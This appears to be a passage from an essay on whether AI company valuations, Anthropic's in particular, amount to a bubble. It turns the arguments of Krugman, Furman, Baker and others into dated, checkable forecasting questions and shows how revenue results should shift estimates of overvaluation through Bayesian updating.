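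The second question is about who captures the profits. It names only Anthropic because the company publishes audited accounts and because the argument about competition applies to it most directly.

*Will Anthropic report operating income of at least $80 billion for 2031?*

- The source is the company's annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, filed by 30 June 2032.
- Operating income means the figure under American accounting rules, with pay in shares counted as a cost.
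- If Anthropic has gone bankrupt, the answer is "no". If another company has bought it, the buyer's published figure for that business decides, and without such a figure the question is void.

The $80 billion comes from the offer price. Profit of $156 billion after tax in 2036 is about $208 billion before tax. To reach that with profit growing by 20% a year, a company would need to earn about $84 billion before tax in 2031. Operating income is a better measure than net profit here because accounting changes that have little to do with customers can move net profit sharply.

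The answers are most useful together. If productivity booms but Anthropic misses its threshold, Krugman's claim about who captures the profits will look right. If both answers are "no", the payoff will not have come, and we will have learned little about who would have captured it. Two "yes" answers would refute most of his case against Anthropic's price. Krugman might prefer other thresholds, but he would have to choose them before 2031.

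### The case for the prices: a small chance of an enormous payoff

Furman gives the most compact argument on the other side, though he tells Krugman that he takes different sides on different days and wouldn't be surprised if AI were a bubble. He keeps his money in a global index fund, which he describes as an implicit bet that AI isn't a bubble. But this is weak evidence of his opinion about AI, since many people hold index funds because they doubt they can beat the market, not because they think every price is right.

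His argument is that Anthropic doesn't need a high probability of "taking over everything in the world" to justify its valuation. It combines a forecast (there is a small chance of an enormous payoff) with a judgment of value (that chance is worth the price). He gives no numbers, so suppose that Anthropic is worth $0.5 trillion in ordinary circumstances and $50 trillion today if it takes over much of the economy. A price of $1.5 trillion is fair if the chance $p$ satisfies

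$$50p + 0.5(1-p) = 1.5$$

which gives a probability of about 2%.

A company worth $50 trillion today would have to be worth about $130 trillion in 2036 to give investors a required return of 10% a year. With a price-earnings ratio of 25 and a 30% margin, it would need about $17 trillion in revenue, or a third of American GDP that year. Shareholders would also have to keep the profits, and governments might object to that.

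Like the uncertainty defense, this argument is compatible with almost any outcome, because something with a 2% chance usually doesn't happen. It can be tested earlier, since a company on that path has to grow by about 74% a year. Its revenue would be about $190 billion in 2028, but Anthropic reportedly projects the same amount, so revenue that year can't distinguish an enormous success from an ordinary one. By 2030, revenue on that path would be nearly $600 billion.

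*Will Anthropic report revenue of at least $500 billion for 2030?*

- The source is its annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, filed by 30 June 2031.
- Revenue means the total under American accounting rules.
- The rules for bankruptcy and purchase by another company are the same as in the question on operating income.

Suppose that Anthropic has an 80% chance of passing this threshold if it is heading for the enormous payoff, and a 3% chance otherwise. If it didn't pass, the 2% chance of the payoff would fall to about 0.4%. The payoff would then add only $0.2 trillion to the company's value instead of $1 trillion, and this justification of the 2026 price would mostly be gone. Furman could choose different numbers, but with any such numbers his argument could fail the test.

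### Payoffs and crashes that are still to come

"The payoff is still to come" and "the crash is still to come" have the same weakness, which is that they give no date. Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, writes that nobody can predict when a bubble will burst, but expects a big fall anyway. He does estimate its size, saying that a return to the average price-earnings ratio would wipe out around $40 trillion of the market's $80 trillion. Shares fell sharply three days after he published, which is to his credit, but another year of gains would not have shown him to be wrong. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, also gives no date for his revenue threshold, which is that the AI giants need at least $1 trillion a year, and more likely $1.5 trillion, to break even.

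The INET article compares technology executives' forecasts to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to see. Russell argued that the person who asserts such a thing has to provide the evidence. The article lists executives who gave dates for artificial general intelligence, such as 2026 or 2029, and objects that a missed date never matters because a new one replaces it. But it also asserts, without a date, that the AI boom is a bubble, and Russell's rule applies to that claim too. Its claim that no AI company has a feasible path to profit is easier to test. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then a loss in the third.

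At a 10% required return, a payoff that arrives five years late is worth 38% less today, so someone who keeps postponing the forecast payoff has to keep raising it to justify the same price. Similarly, each year of strong returns increases the size of the crash needed to prove a critic's original warning right.

Furman learned this with Tesla, which he called a bubble in April 2017, when it became worth more than Ford or General Motors while making fewer than 100,000 cars. The shares have since risen by about 2,000%, and he tells Krugman that no collapse could now make that call correct. That is nearly true, because the shares would have to fall by about 88% to leave a 2017 buyer with a return of 10% a year, and by 95% to return to the 2017 price.

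### Lists of warning signs

Some writers list things to watch instead of making a single claim. The Brookings Institution's *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), which shares its title with Sarkar and Wells's paper, lists six: AI investment, how long data centers take to build, adoption, the price of AI products, competition between companies, and public trust.

All six are relevant, but Brookings doesn't say what level of any of them should cause alarm or how to combine them. Some can also conflict. Lower prices reduce revenue from each customer but speed up adoption, so a price cut could count as a good sign or a bad one. If three of the six look worrying, readers can still disagree about whether there is a bubble.

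Krugman has his own informal list of bubble signs. He remembers bars showing financial news instead of sports in the late 1990s and television programs about flipping houses before 2008. He saw no such popular obsession in November 2026, which should count against a bubble, but nobody can say by how much without a weight fixed beforehand.

Wang and Chen offer a more elaborate framework with five parts: how exposed each asset is to AI, its fundamental value, its price pattern, the hype around it, and whether the spending pays for itself. Analysts use these to sort each part of the industry into one of four classes: buildout, boom, bubble risk and fragile bubble. An asset belongs in "bubble risk" if its price accelerates faster than its fundamentals while sentiment is strong and evidence of payback is weak. The framework has no numerical thresholds between classes, so two careful analysts could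 put Nvidia in different ones.

Wang and Chen begin to make their framework testable by writing down a regression that would estimate the probability of a fall larger than some threshold within some period, using measures of overvaluation, price patterns, hype and payback risk. Fitting the regression to past data would set the weights on these measures, but Wang and Chen haven't done this or specified the threshold and period.

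Someone could make the argument testable by choosing a 40% fall within 24 months as the outcome to predict, fitting the model to data up to 2025, publishing the weights and scoring the resulting probabilities in 2028. The weights would be unreliable, though, because there have been so few independent booms. Equal weights, announced in advance, might predict just as well.

Single items on a list are easier to make testable. For example, "AI investment" could become a claim that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2027. Readers could check this against the companies' accounts by early 2028. The claim that such spending predicts low returns is separate, and somebody would have to make it before the accounts come out.

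### Updating on a revenue shortfall

Suppose that someone wants to know whether Anthropic was overvalued at $1.5 trillion, and will look at its 2028 revenue. The company's own projection is at least $190 billion, while steady growth toward the $520 billion of the simple reverse valuation would give about $95 billion. These invented probabilities describe what might happen in each case:

| Revenue in 2028 | Chance if overvalued | Chance if fairly priced | Ratio |
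|---|---|---|---|
| $190 billion or more | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| $95 billion to $190 billion | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| below $95 billion | 40% | 10% | 4 |

The rule for updating is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{ratio}$$

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, tells Krugman that AI is "probably a bubble". If we take this to mean a 60% chance that Anthropic is overvalued, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Revenue below $95 billion would raise the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If revenue reaches $190 billion, they fall to 0.6 to 1, or 38%. Revenue of $150 billion would miss the company's forecast by a wide margin, but with these numbers it would leave the probability at 60%, because that result is equally likely whether Anthropic is overvalued or fairly priced.

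The starting point matters as much as the evidence.

| Chance of overvaluation beforehand | After $190 billion or more | After less than $95 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 50% |
| 60% | 38% | 86% |
| 90% | 78% | 97% |

A skeptic who starts out 90% sure that AI investment is overvalued will still think overvaluation is likely after a good result, and a defender who starts at 20% will be undecided after a terrible one. They can reasonably disagree for years, but each result has to move both of their estimates in the same direction.

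The calculation also helps identify arguments that count every outcome as support. If a shortfall would raise someone's probability of overvaluation, then the absence of a shortfall must lower it. A critic who would call weak revenue proof of a bubble and strong revenue a sign of mania breaks this rule, and so does a defender who would take both as evidence that valuations are justified.

Furman's small chance of an enormous payoff satisfies the rule, but the 2028 accounts are nearly useless for testing whether that chance exists. Anthropic's 2028 revenue will probably be about the same whether the chance is 2% or zero, so every ratio in the table is close to 1. People who defend the price this way can fairly say that a shortfall in 2028 wouldn't change their minds, but then they can't cite strong 2028 revenue as support either.
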